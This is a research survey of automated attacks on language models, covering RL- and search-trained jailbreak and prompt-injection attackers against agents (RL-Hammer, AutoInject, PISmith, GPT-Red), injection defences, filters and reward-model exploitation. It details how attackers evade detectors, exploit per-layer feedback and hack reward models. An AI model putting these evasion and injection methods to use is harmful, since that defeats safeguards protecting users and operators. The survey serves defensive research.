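The attacker in these four results was well informed. It started as a language model with no safety training and was given the methods section of the paper on each defence. Its reward also used perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under the target model. Calculating perplexity requires the target's output probabilities, which ordinary chat users don't get. The results therefore show that the defences fail against an attacker with score-based access, but not how quickly an attacker who sees only finished replies could learn to beat them.

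### Filters and the search attack

The other eight results come from search, and human attackers also broke all eight defences. The test was AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools to do office tasks while reading text that may contain injected instructions. In the search attack, a language model varies earlier attempts, using up to 800 queries per case. The static attack is a fixed template that comes with the benchmark.

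The main test in the table uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a modified version of Llama 3.3 70B. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the model in the main test completed.

| Defence | Main test, static / search | GPT-5 Mini, static / search | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% / 100% | 0% / 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% / 99% | 0% / 47% | 75% |
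| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% / 95% | 0% / 69% | 73% |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% / 96% | – | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% / 90% | 0% / 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% / 94% | 0% / 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% / 71% | 0% / 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% / 90% | 0% / 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% / 89% | 0% / 71% | 58% |

GPT-5 Mini resisted every static attack even without a defence. Anyone who tested a new filter on that model with the static template would have measured an attack success rate of 0% even if the filter did nothing. Search still succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of cases.

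Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness. That fits the results on Gemini, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting reduced the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. Part of that drop may be luck, because the search attack ran only once per case and its results vary a lot between runs. The researchers expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not try one.

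PIGuard held up best among the filters on Gemini, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 74% to 39%. A filter that blocks so much harmless text would be hard to use in a product. The researchers still recommend filters as one layer of protection, because filters stop unsophisticated attacks and are easy to add.

An attacker's access matters especially for filters. The search attack received each detector's confidence score as well as its decision, so it could tell when a rewording had made a text look less suspicious. A deployed product may return the same refusal whether a filter or the model blocked the request. Suppose an attack has to pass an input filter, the model's own safety training and an output filter, and an untrained attacker gets past each of them one time in ten. If these chances are independent, it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, which is too rare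 for it to learn quickly. If it can see which layer stopped it, or can practise on a copy of each layer, it can learn to beat each one separately, starting from a success rate of 10%. Stacking filters therefore protects a system better when the attacker can't get separate feedback on each layer.

Knowing how a defence works also helps the attacker. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker had no information about the defence and in 95% when it knew the design. The informed attacker wrote instructions that behaved differently in MELON's second run.

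These results do not show whether RL is a stronger method than search, because Nasr and colleagues did not report both for any one defence. The success rates cannot be compared between defences, because each defence was tested with the benchmark and attack that suited it. The 12 defences also do not represent everything a developer could do. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the model plans all its actions before reading untrusted text, because the attack would be bound to fail in most of the selected cases.

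### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants and the search attack both tried the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one participant succeeded on every combination, while the search attack succeeded on 69% of them.

The comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each combination and one success was enough, whereas search had a single run, although the people did not know which defence they faced, if any. Three participants tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded in 75% of cases, and search did better than the other two. These results suggest that one automated search performs about as well as a very good individual, but that a large and varied group finds attacks it misses. The comparison did not include RL.

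If a crowd of people is effective because its members try different attacks, an RL attacker that has collapsed onto one strategy is an especially poor substitute. Rewarding diversity might close some of the gap, but none of these studies compared a diverse RL attacker with a group of people.

### Newer defences and frontier models

Nasr and colleagues argue that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise, and that a defence has to train against attacks that keep adapting to it. Bullwinkel and colleagues do this by alternately training an attacker and a defender. The defender also earns rewards for helpful answers to harmless requests, since otherwise it could score well by refusing everything. The attacker has to be competent from the start, because the defender would beat a beginner in almost every exchange and learn little.

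This training lowered the success rate of attacks on the defender, Qwen2.5-7B, from 19% to 5% on HarmBench and from 86% to 21% on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests. The model's general knowledge scores barely changed, but it answered fewer of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones (89%, down from 99%, on one benchmark). The success rate fell less, from 39% to 24%, on an older collection of jailbreaks written in an unfamiliar style. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the attacker's narrow range of strategies caused this. All these figures come from static tests, not from a new attacker trained against the finished defender.

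The most recent of these results for frontier models is an attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Song and colleagues trained their attacker only on a surrogate, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. With ten attempts per request, the attacker succeeded on 98.8% of AdvBench requests against Llama and 71.0% against Claude.

The 71.0% is the share of requests for which at least one of ten attempts succeeded. If attempts at the same request are independent, the average success rate per attempt could be anywhere from about 12%, if all requests are equally hard, to 71%, if some requests always succeed and the rest never do. Claude still resisted the transferred attack better than the small model did. TROJail, an earlier trained attacker, reached only 11.0% against Claude with the same ten attempts, so the choice of attacker affected the result more than the choice of target.

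The best strategies also differed between targets. Fictional settings worked best against GPT-5 Mini, while requests for step-by-step or very specific detail worked better against Claude. An attacker that has settled on fictional settings could therefore make Claude look fairly safe, and a developer would learn more from one that keeps using several strategies.

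## Language-model agents that read untrusted content

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account. Much of what it reads comes from strangers, so an attacker can hide a prompt injection in that content without access to the user's account. Researchers call this an indirect prompt injection. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the chat and tries to override the product developer's instructions, such as an order never to reveal a PIN.

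### What the attacker can and cannot touch

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, which presents a defence called RETA, states the threat model for indirect injections formally. At step $t$, the agent acts on the context

$$H_t = (s,\; t_u,\; a_{1:t-1},\; o_{1:t-1})$$

where $s$ is the developer's system prompt, $t_u$ the user's task, $a$ the agent's earlier actions and $o$ its observations, meaning whatever its tools returned. The attacker can replace some of the observations. It can't change the system prompt, the user's task, the agent's actions, the model's weights or the software that executes the tool calls.

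The attacker wants the agent to complete a task $t_{\text{adv}}$ that differs from the user's. When the run ends, a program $\Phi_{\text{adv}}$ checks the full record $\tau$ of what the agent did. The attack succeeds if $\Phi_{\text{adv}}(\tau) = 1$, for example because the agent sent a file to the attacker's address. A second check, $\Phi_{u}(\tau)$, shows whether the agent completed the user's task.

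The second check matters because refusing is usually the right response for a chat model facing a jailbreak, but a poor one for an agent facing an injection. An agent that stops work at every suspicious email can't give users the inbox summary they asked for. Researchers therefore report the attack success rate together with the share of user tasks the agent completes with and without an attack.

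Threat models differ in how much of the agent's input the attacker controls. *AdvAgent* (Xu, Kang et al., 2025) lets the attacker edit a web page's code in places that a browser doesn't display, which gives the attacker more control than only being able to post a comment on the page. The attack succeeds if the agent performs the right operation with the wrong value, such as buying Nvidia shares when the user asked for Microsoft. The attacker, a language model trained on successful and failed injections, succeeded in 97.5% of 440 tasks against an agent running on GPT-4V, which is now several generations old.

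*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) gives its attacker less access. The attacker can alter one tool response or a few unimportant files, but not privileged ones such as the file holding the user's standing instructions to the agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text where the attack will go. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks these rules, for instance by not fitting the tool's output format.

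A threat model should also specify whether a person approves the agent's actions. *Learning to Inject* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 kept asking for clarification before acting, which the benchmark's software could not handle because it was designed for agents that act immediately. If an agent asks before it sends money, the attacker has to deceive the user as well as the model. The agent in OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser asks for confirmation before some purchases and emails, and OpenAI advises users to read these requests carefully.

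### Why the first success is hard to find

A judge can give partial credit for a jailbreak that gets a half-compliant answer, but an injection has to produce a particular tool call with the right arguments, such as the exact account number and amount, and a near miss usually scores zero. The agent may also need many steps to finish the attacker's task. If it complies with 80% probability at each of ten steps, it finishes about 11% of the time. At 50% per step, it finishes about once in 1,000 runs, so an attacker that trains on groups of eight attempts needs about 1,000 queries to get one group it can learn from.

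Two benchmarks show how much task length matters. InjecAgent tests a single decision and offers the agent only two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants. AgentDojo gives the agent every tool in a simulated office, bank, travel service or Slack workspace, and checks whether the attacker's task changed the environment's state.

Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) report in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* that their attack, RL-Hammer, succeeded against GPT-4o in 98% of cases on InjecAgent and 51% on AgentDojo. They also gave GPT-4o the attacker's tasks as ordinary user requests, and it completed only 63% of them. On AgentDojo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 26% of the attacker's tasks when they were injected and 40% when they were ordinary requests. Many of the attacks may therefore have failed because the agent couldn't do the task, which is poor protection because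 a more capable agent could.

### RL-Hammer: an easy target beside the hard one

RL-Hammer trains Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to turn a plain statement of the attacker's goal into a prompt injection. With ordinary GRPO, the attacker succeeded about 60% of the time against another copy of the same model, but almost never against commercial models or models with special defences. Training it against an easy target first and a hard one later also failed, because it had specialised too much on the easy target.

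Wen and colleagues therefore submit every injection to both models at once. If $f_1$ is the robust target and $f_2$ the easy one, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the injection works on both} \\ \alpha & \text{if it works only on } f_1 \\ 1-\alpha & \text{if it works only on } f_2 \\ 0 & \text{if it works on neither} \end{cases}$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Early on, nearly all of the reward comes from the easy target. Some of the tricks that work there also work on the robust target now and then, and because these earn more, training shifts towards them. The researchers also removed the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, which had slowed learning, and gave no reward for outputs in the wrong format, because the attacker had begun to write endless repetitive prompts.

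The attacker trained on 310 goals, making eight attempts at each goal in each of 40 passes, or about 99,000 injections in total. On 100 new InjecAgent cases, it succeeded against GPT-4o in 98% of cases, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 92%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 83%, Claude Sonnet 4 in 77% and GPT-5 in 72%. Before training, it had succeeded against these models in at most 3% of cases. The paper's text gives a success rate of at least 80% for every target, but its results for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 are lower.

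Attacking GPT-5 required a further intermediate step. An attacker trained with GPT-5-mini as its robust target never succeeded against GPT-5. The 72% success rate comes from an attacker trained against both models.

The attacker can learn a very simple strategy. It often puts the same sentences before and after every goal, and Wen and colleagues note that someone could therefore discard the model and reuse those sentences as a template. Rewarding variety didn't help much, because the attacker raised its diversity scores by changing the capitalisation or starting with an irrelevant question, while keeping the same underlying strategy.

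The attacker can also learn to avoid filters meant to catch such a template. Wen and colleagues added a reward for evading a detector built on GPT-4o-mini, which had caught 85% of the attacker's earlier injections. After retraining, all of the injections evaded this detector and three others, and 97% still worked, apparently against the easily attacked Llama model.

### AutoInject: comparing failures with one another

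*Learning to Inject* deals with sparse rewards in a different way. Its attacker, AutoInject, is even smaller (Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters) and trains afresh for each pair of user task and attacker goal, with at most 260 queries. It writes a suffix for a fixed instruction. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, compares each new suffix $x$ with the best one so far, $x^*$, and estimates the probability that the new one is more likely to work. The full reward is

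$$R = \alpha\, r_{\text{sec}} + \beta\, r_{\text{util}} + \gamma\, P(x \succ x^*)$$

where $r_{\text{sec}}$ shows whether the attack worked and $r_{\text{util}}$ whether the agent still completed the user's task. Two failed suffixes now receive different rewards, so GRPO has something to learn from. The comparison is only GPT-4o-mini's guess and could mislead the attacker, so its weight $\gamma$ changes during training to let real successes count for more once they occur.

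An experiment on AgentDojo's banking tasks separates the contributions of the comparison and of RL. These are the attack success rates:

| Version of the attack | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full AutoInject | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| Without comparisons | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Without RL updates | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Without either | 90.5% | 17.4% |

An untrained attacker that kept trying was nearly as good as the full method against the easier model, but combining comparisons with RL doubled the success rate against the harder one. An evolutionary search with the same query budget, modelled on the one Nasr and colleagues used to break published defences, reached 13.9% against GPT-5-nano. It did about as well as AutoInject on two small open models.

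Across all of AgentDojo, AutoInject succeeded in 58% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 48% against GPT-4.1-nano and 11% against GPT-5-nano, compared with 24%, 20% and 2% for the best fixed templates. On the banking tasks, it succeeded in 13% of cases against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an additional commercial filter, compared with 6% for the best template. On a set of especially hard tasks, it succeeded in 7 of 32 cases (22%) against the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, compared with 1 of 32 (3%) for the best template.

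GPT-5-nano completed more user tasks under attack (90%) than without one (80%). The researchers attribute this increase to the attacker's reward for completed user tasks. Selection may also contribute, because the attacker can try up to 260 suffixes and keep the best, while the figure without an attack comes from ordinary runs.

An attacker outside a laboratory rarely knows whether the user's task succeeded, so *Learning to Inject* also tests whether finished suffixes transfer to other models. With one fixed goal, suffixes that AutoInject found on GPT-5-nano succeeded in 45% of cases against GPT-4o-mini, compared with 23% for RL-Hammer. Against three other models, AutoInject's suffixes succeeded in less than 8% of cases. RL-Hammer had a budget of 3,900 queries in this comparison. If that was the total, it was about 4% of the budget that its original settings imply, and the comparison probably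 understates what RL-Hammer can do.

### PISmith: keeping the attacker curious

*PISmith* trains its attacker, a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, using only whether each injection worked, without an easy target or a second source of feedback. The paper identifies two reasons why plain GRPO fails in this setting.

The first problem is a loss of entropy, meaning that the attacker's wording becomes more predictable. After one lucky success, GRPO makes similar wording more likely, and soon all the attempts in a group look alike and fail together. PISmith adds an entropy bonus only when entropy falls below a limit such as 0.5, because a constant bonus would turn the injections into gibberish. The bonus is largest when the average reward is low and shrinks as the attacker begins to succeed.

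The second cause is that rare successes have too little influence on training. GRPO scores each attempt by its distance from the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation. With one success in a group of eight, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33. The success then scores 2.65 and each failure −0.38, so the seven failures together count exactly as much as the one success. Because a success is more informative than a failure, PISmith multiplies the score of each success by

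$$\gamma(\bar r) = 1 + (\gamma_{\max} - 1)\,\frac{\theta - \bar r}{\theta} \qquad \text{if } \bar r < \theta$$

and by 1 otherwise, where $\bar r$ is the average reward and $\theta$ a threshold. With $\gamma_{\max} = 5$ and, for illustration, $\theta = 0.5$, the success in this example counts four times as much as before.

The researchers tested these changes on the 8-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign with 13 sets of tasks, such as answering questions about a document that contains an injection. The attacker had trained on 100 examples from one of the sets. Averaged over all 13, PISmith succeeded on 87% of single attempts, compared with 48% for RL-Hammer and 5% for plain GRPO. PISmith's rate fell to 9% without the entropy bonus and to 57% without the extra weight for successes. Weighting successes therefore helps little unless the attacker keeps exploring long enough to find successful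 attacks.

On AgentDojo, single attempts succeeded in 62% of cases against GPT-4o-mini, 64% against GPT-4.1-nano and 24% against GPT-5-nano. The rate against GPT-5-nano rose to 52% when the attacker also trained on tasks from a second, more varied benchmark. A tester who had stopped after the first training run would have reported less than half that rate.

The table summarises the three attackers:

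| | RL-Hammer | AutoInject | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's size | 8 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 4 billion |
| Feedback from the target | Whether the injection worked | Whether it worked; in the main tests, also whether the user's task succeeded | Whether it worked |
| Other help | An easy second target | Comparisons by GPT-4o-mini | None |
| What the attacker keeps | A policy for new cases | A suffix for each case | A policy for new cases |
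| Success on AgentDojo | GPT-4o 51%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 26% | Gemini 2.5 Flash 58%, GPT-4.1-nano 48%, GPT-5-nano 11% | GPT-4o-mini 62%, GPT-4.1-nano 64%, GPT-5-nano 24% to 52% |

The last row can't be used to rank the methods, because AutoInject could use up to 260 queries on each test case, while PISmith's figures are for single attempts by an attacker that had finished training.

All the commercial targets are old. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and the newest targets belong to the GPT-5 family of August 2025. Newer models have been harder to attack directly. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, neither RL-Hammer nor PISmith ever succeeded against GPT-5.6.

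### OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser

In December 2025, OpenAI described an RL-trained attacker for Atlas, in which an agent reads pages, clicks and types in the user's own browser.

OpenAI's attacker is a frontier language model. While it reasons about an attack, it can send a draft injection to a simulator, which simulates how the agent would respond and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the draft, and repeats the process several times before submitting a final version. It learns both from the records it reads during one attack and from the RL updates that follow many attacks. OpenAI expects its attacker to have an advantage over outside attackers because it hides its agents' full reasoning from outsiders.

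OpenAI gives three reasons for choosing RL:

- The attacker's tasks, such as getting the agent to make a bank transfer, take many steps and produce a reward only at the end, which RL can handle.
- A frontier model can serve directly as the attacker, so the attacker improves whenever the company's models do.
- RL can make use of large amounts of computation, and its cycle of trial and error resembles the way human attackers adapt.

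The first reason needs a qualification, since plain RL had almost no success against robust targets in RL-Hammer's tests or against MetaSecAlign in PISmith's. Without its comparisons, AutoInject still learned something but did worse against GPT-5-nano. The simulator probably accounts for much of the attacker's success here, because an attacker that can read why the agent refused doesn't depend on lucky guesses.

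In OpenAI's example, the attack is an email in the user's inbox. When the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. According to OpenAI, the attacker could direct the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red teaming or in external reports. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It also used records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the model's context.

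The account contains no success rates, before or after the update, and no comparison with an attacker that had the simulator but no RL training. It shows that the method found at least one serious weakness, but not how much safer the update made the agent. OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.

### GPT-Red: attacker and defender train together

The Atlas attacker and the agent took turns: the attacker found weaknesses, and then OpenAI retrained the agent. In July 2026, the company described a successor, GPT-Red, that learns through self-play, with the attacker and its targets training at the same time. One round has five steps:

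1. The system picks a task, one of several defending models, a goal for the attacker and a place for the injection, such as a search result.
2. The attacker tests drafts on the defender. A tool returns the defender's actions, comments from judging models and often the probabilities of the defender's words. The attacker then submits one final version.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the threat model, and these earn no reward.
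4. The defender continues its task from the point where it meets the injection.
5. RL updates both the attacker and the defender.

In simplified form, the rewards for an indirect injection are

$$r_{\text{attacker}} = v\,\Phi_{\text{adv}}(\tau), \qquad r_{\text{defender}} = \big(1 - \Phi_{\text{adv}}(\tau)\big)\,\Phi_{u}(\tau)$$

where $v$ is 1 for a valid attack and 0 for an invalid one. The two don't always add up to the same total. If the defender refuses to do anything, both sides get zero, so it can't win by abandoning the user's task.

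In self-play, the defender learns too, so the attacker's problem is no longer the ordinary MDP it was with a frozen target. Every time the defender learns to resist a trick, the attacker's success rate drops until the attacker finds another. Training against a changing defender is less stable in principle, but it also produces a series of gradually harder targets, much like the one Yin and colleagues put together by hand. Wallace and colleagues found that simple attacks, such as a fake message from the developer, appeared early in training and more elaborate ones only later.

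In one of the later attacks, GPT-Red fills a search result with text that imitates the defender's private reasoning, including a made-up policy and a command that would leak data. The defender treats this text as a conclusion it has already reached and runs the command.

Several smaller experiments support GPT-Red's design. The researchers trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a prompted model, a prompted model that could test its drafts, and a model that learned through self-play. The self-play attacker produced the defenders most robust to direct injections. An attacker trained alone mainly learned to beat the defender it had trained against. In self-play with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow type of attack, so GPT-Red trained against many defenders. In a run with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, which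 suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

GPT-Red was trained from GPT-5.5 with about as much computation as OpenAI uses for RL on one of its production models. Few outsiders could afford that, and none could observe the defending models as closely. GPT-Red therefore resembles a developer looking for weaknesses more than a typical criminal.

### How strong GPT-Red is

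OpenAI's announcement of the work, *GPT‑Red* (2026), compares GPT-Red with human attackers. Both attacked GPT-5.1 in scenarios that came from a 2025 competition on indirect prompt injection and differed from GPT-Red's training tasks. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human attackers in 13%. These figures, like the others on GPT-Red, are OpenAI's own measurements.

Much of GPT-Red's lead over the human attackers may have little to do with RL. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write an attack without testing it, and far better when it could query the target first. GPT-Red did best of all, but its lead over GPT-5.5 under the same conditions, which is the fair comparison for judging its training, was smaller. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may think of new scenarios and kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

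A test on OpenAI's Codex coding agent, running on GPT-5.4 mini, comes closer to isolating the effect of attack training. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5, which lacked that training, tried to steal data with the same tools in ten new scenarios, with three runs each. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but the result agrees with AutoInject's, where RL also helped most against the harder target.

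GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent, built by Andon Labs, talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, getting the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. It used false metadata to make a message appear to come from an administrator. An attack developed in a simulation can therefore work on a live product, at least when the simulation is accurate.

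### How robust GPT-5.6 became

After GPT-Red had finished training, OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. The results vary widely from test to test:

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Attacks that imitate the model's reasoning | Fewer than 10% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, down from over 95% on GPT-5.1 |
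| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and kinds of task left out of training | The defender succeeded in between just over 50% and 89% of cases |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | None succeeded, after a person corrected one grading error |

The 0.05% figure, or one attack in 2,000, is the one most likely to be repeated, but it covers only direct injections, not those in an email that an agent reads on a user's behalf. The result in the fourth row is much less favourable, partly because the researchers reserved the attacks with the highest success rates for that test. Grading errors also keep any model from reaching 100% on it.

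Even a low rate can matter if an attacker can try often. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* puts the success rate of the stronger injections at about 3.8% and points out that many would get through in hundreds or thousands of attempts. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.038)^n$$

which reaches 50% after 18 attempts and 98% after 100. At 0.05%, 100 attempts would give a chance of about 5%. Real attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are easier than others, so repeated attempts on a hard scenario would help less than this. OpenAI's tests also left out the safeguards that surround the model in its products, which would stop some of the attacks.

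A bigger limitation is that GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 was then trained to resist it. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red could still adjust its drafts to GPT-5.6's responses, but its weights stayed the same. Shah and colleagues trained a new attacker against each defended model they tested. The low rates for GPT-5.6 are therefore good evidence that it resists GPT-Red, but weaker evidence that it would resist an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 itself.

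The attacker that Yin and colleagues trained against GPT-5.6-Terra did that, and it succeeded in 18.3% of single attempts. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's figures, because Terra and Sol are different versions of GPT-5.6 and the benchmarks also differ. But the attacker, which has four billion parameters, did better against Terra than GPT-Red, which started from GPT-5.5, did in OpenAI's competition scenarios.

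OpenAI reports that the training did not reduce GPT-5.6's general abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests. OpenAI had already used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train its models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. The steady improvement from one model to the next therefore reflects several generations of this training and other changes between releases.

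### RETA: training the defender on stored attacks

RETA also trains both the attacker and the defender with RL, but one after the other. In the first stage, the attacker trains against a frozen model without defences, and the system stores every injection that works. In the second, the defender trains on the stored injections. This takes much less computation than self-play, but the attacker never responds to what the defender has learned.

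The stored attacks need to be varied. In a pilot experiment, a defender trained on RL-Hammer injections, most of which followed two templates, resisted familiar attacks better, but the success rate of one unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. RETA therefore rewards its attacker for new strategies. A language model describes the strategy behind each injection, and the reward is higher when a dictionary of earlier strategies explains that strategy less well.

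The defender receives separate rewards for not completing the attacker's task, completing the user's task, and reasoning soundly before each action. A judge checks whether the defender has pointed out any text that tries to redirect it, and whether its next tool call follows from the user's task alone. The researchers argue that an attacker can reword an injection endlessly but can't change what the user asked for, so the user's task is a more reliable guide than how the injected text looks.

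RETA was tested on two small models against six adaptive attacks, including RL-Hammer, AutoInject and PISmith. Each entry gives the average attack success rate, followed by the share of user tasks the agent completed with an attack present and then without one.

| Defence | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1%; 57.5%, 61.9% | 14.2%; 47.1%, 48.5% |
| MetaSecAlign | 12.5%; 69.2%, 64.9% | 5.0%; 47.9%, 46.4% |
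| RETA | 2.9%; 55.8%, 60.8% | 3.8%; 49.2%, 45.4% |

On Qwen3-4B, RETA is clearly more secure than MetaSecAlign, but MetaSecAlign completed considerably more user tasks under attack. On Llama, the difference in security is small. Of 240 runs (six attacks on each of 40 cases), nine (3.8%) succeeded against one defence and twelve (5.0%) against the other.

Without a defence, the six adaptive attacks succeeded only 32.1% of the time against Qwen3-4B, even though the researchers chose the 40 cases because the undefended model was vulnerable in them. Five fixed templates averaged 33.3% on a larger set not selected for vulnerability. The adaptive attacks may have had too little training or too few queries. If so, a stronger attacker would probably beat RETA more than 2.9% of the time. The most successful attack on RETA was an evolutionary search, which succeeded 7.5% of the time on Qwen3-4B and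 5.0% on Llama.

Some of RETA's remaining failures came from too much caution, as when the defender ignored emailed information that it needed for the user's task. In others, the defender wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then called the tool that carried it out. A tester who read only the agent's reasoning would count these runs as successful defences. The security reward depends on the outcome of the whole run, so training never directly checked that each action followed from the reasoning before it.

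## Reward models, text detectors, recommenders and graph models

An attacker on a chat model or an agent usually needs a judge or a checking program to turn the target's response into a reward. Reward models and text detectors normally output a score, which the attacker can use as the reward directly. Recommenders and graph models are exposed differently because they use clicks and links that outsiders supply, which lets an attacker change the data used to make decisions about other people.

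### How ordinary training finds a reward model's errors

A reward model predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Developers train it on human comparisons and then use its score $R(x,y)$, for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, to train a chat model $\pi$ by RL. The chat model maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where the second term is a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting version $\pi_0$. Someone who wanted to attack the reward model could run the same loop. The developer hopes for good answers, but the RL update responds only to the score, so it reinforces an overrated answer as readily as a good one.

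Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a simple case in which the score is the true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$. If both follow normal distributions with mean zero, the average quality of answers with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\; s$$

When quality and error vary equally, half of any gain in score is error. In this model, quality would still rise with the score, but more slowly. In the experiments, quality eventually fell, so the errors of real reward models must be more harmful than those in this model.

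To measure the fall without paying for human ratings, the researchers let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. Its "gold" scores supplied the comparisons for training smaller proxy models, and the researchers then optimised a language model against each proxy. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$ as the distance from the starting model, the gold score under RL followed

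$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. This curve peaks at $d^* = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting value at $e \cdot d^*$, when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout.

Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the loss of quality, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data. The KL penalty acted much like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, produced a similar rise and fall in the gold score without any RL. All of these experiments used laboratory models.

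### An attacker trained on reward models

A deliberate attacker looks for answers that score well and are bad, but the target's score can't show that an answer is bad. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, add a second reward model for this purpose. If $R_1$ is the target and $R_2$ the second model, the attacker's reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ \text{a lower value} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

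where $T(x)$ is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the prompt. The researchers tried values of $\lambda$ from 8 to 12, so the attacker mainly looks for answers that the second model scores very low, as long as the target still rates them above average.

They first tested the attacker in a synthetic setting like that of Gao and colleagues. The strict criterion required the target to rate an answer above average and the gold model to rate it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. The attacker met this criterion on every test prompt, using the most promising of four attempts. A chat model trained for three times the best number of steps met it on 1.3% of prompts. Ordinary over-training therefore exploits a reward model, but it rarely finds errors as severe as those a purpose-built attacker finds.

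The researchers then attacked three leading published reward models. An attack succeeded if the target preferred the attacker's answer to an ordinary one but the judge preferred the ordinary one.

| Target | Attacker, human judges | Attacker, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Attacker, Llama 405B as judge | Over-trained chat model, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
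| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The human figures come from about 50 samples per method. Human judgements support the paper's claim of over 80% success for two of the three targets. On the 70B model, Llama 405B as the judge missed most of the failures that people saw.

Each target had a different weakness. One gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Attacks on one model transferred weakly or not at all to the others.

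The researchers added around 1,000 of these bad answers to the training data, each paired with an ordinary answer marked as preferred, and trained a new reward model. They repeated the attack on the new model, and after two rounds the attack no longer worked. This is better evidence of robustness than a test with an old policy, but the attack can't find answers that both reward models overrate. Chat models trained with the hardened reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for standard training.

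An attacker can also look for such errors without training a policy. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses the reward model's score to steer a language model's generation towards bad answers that score high and good answers that score low.

### Judges deceived by accident

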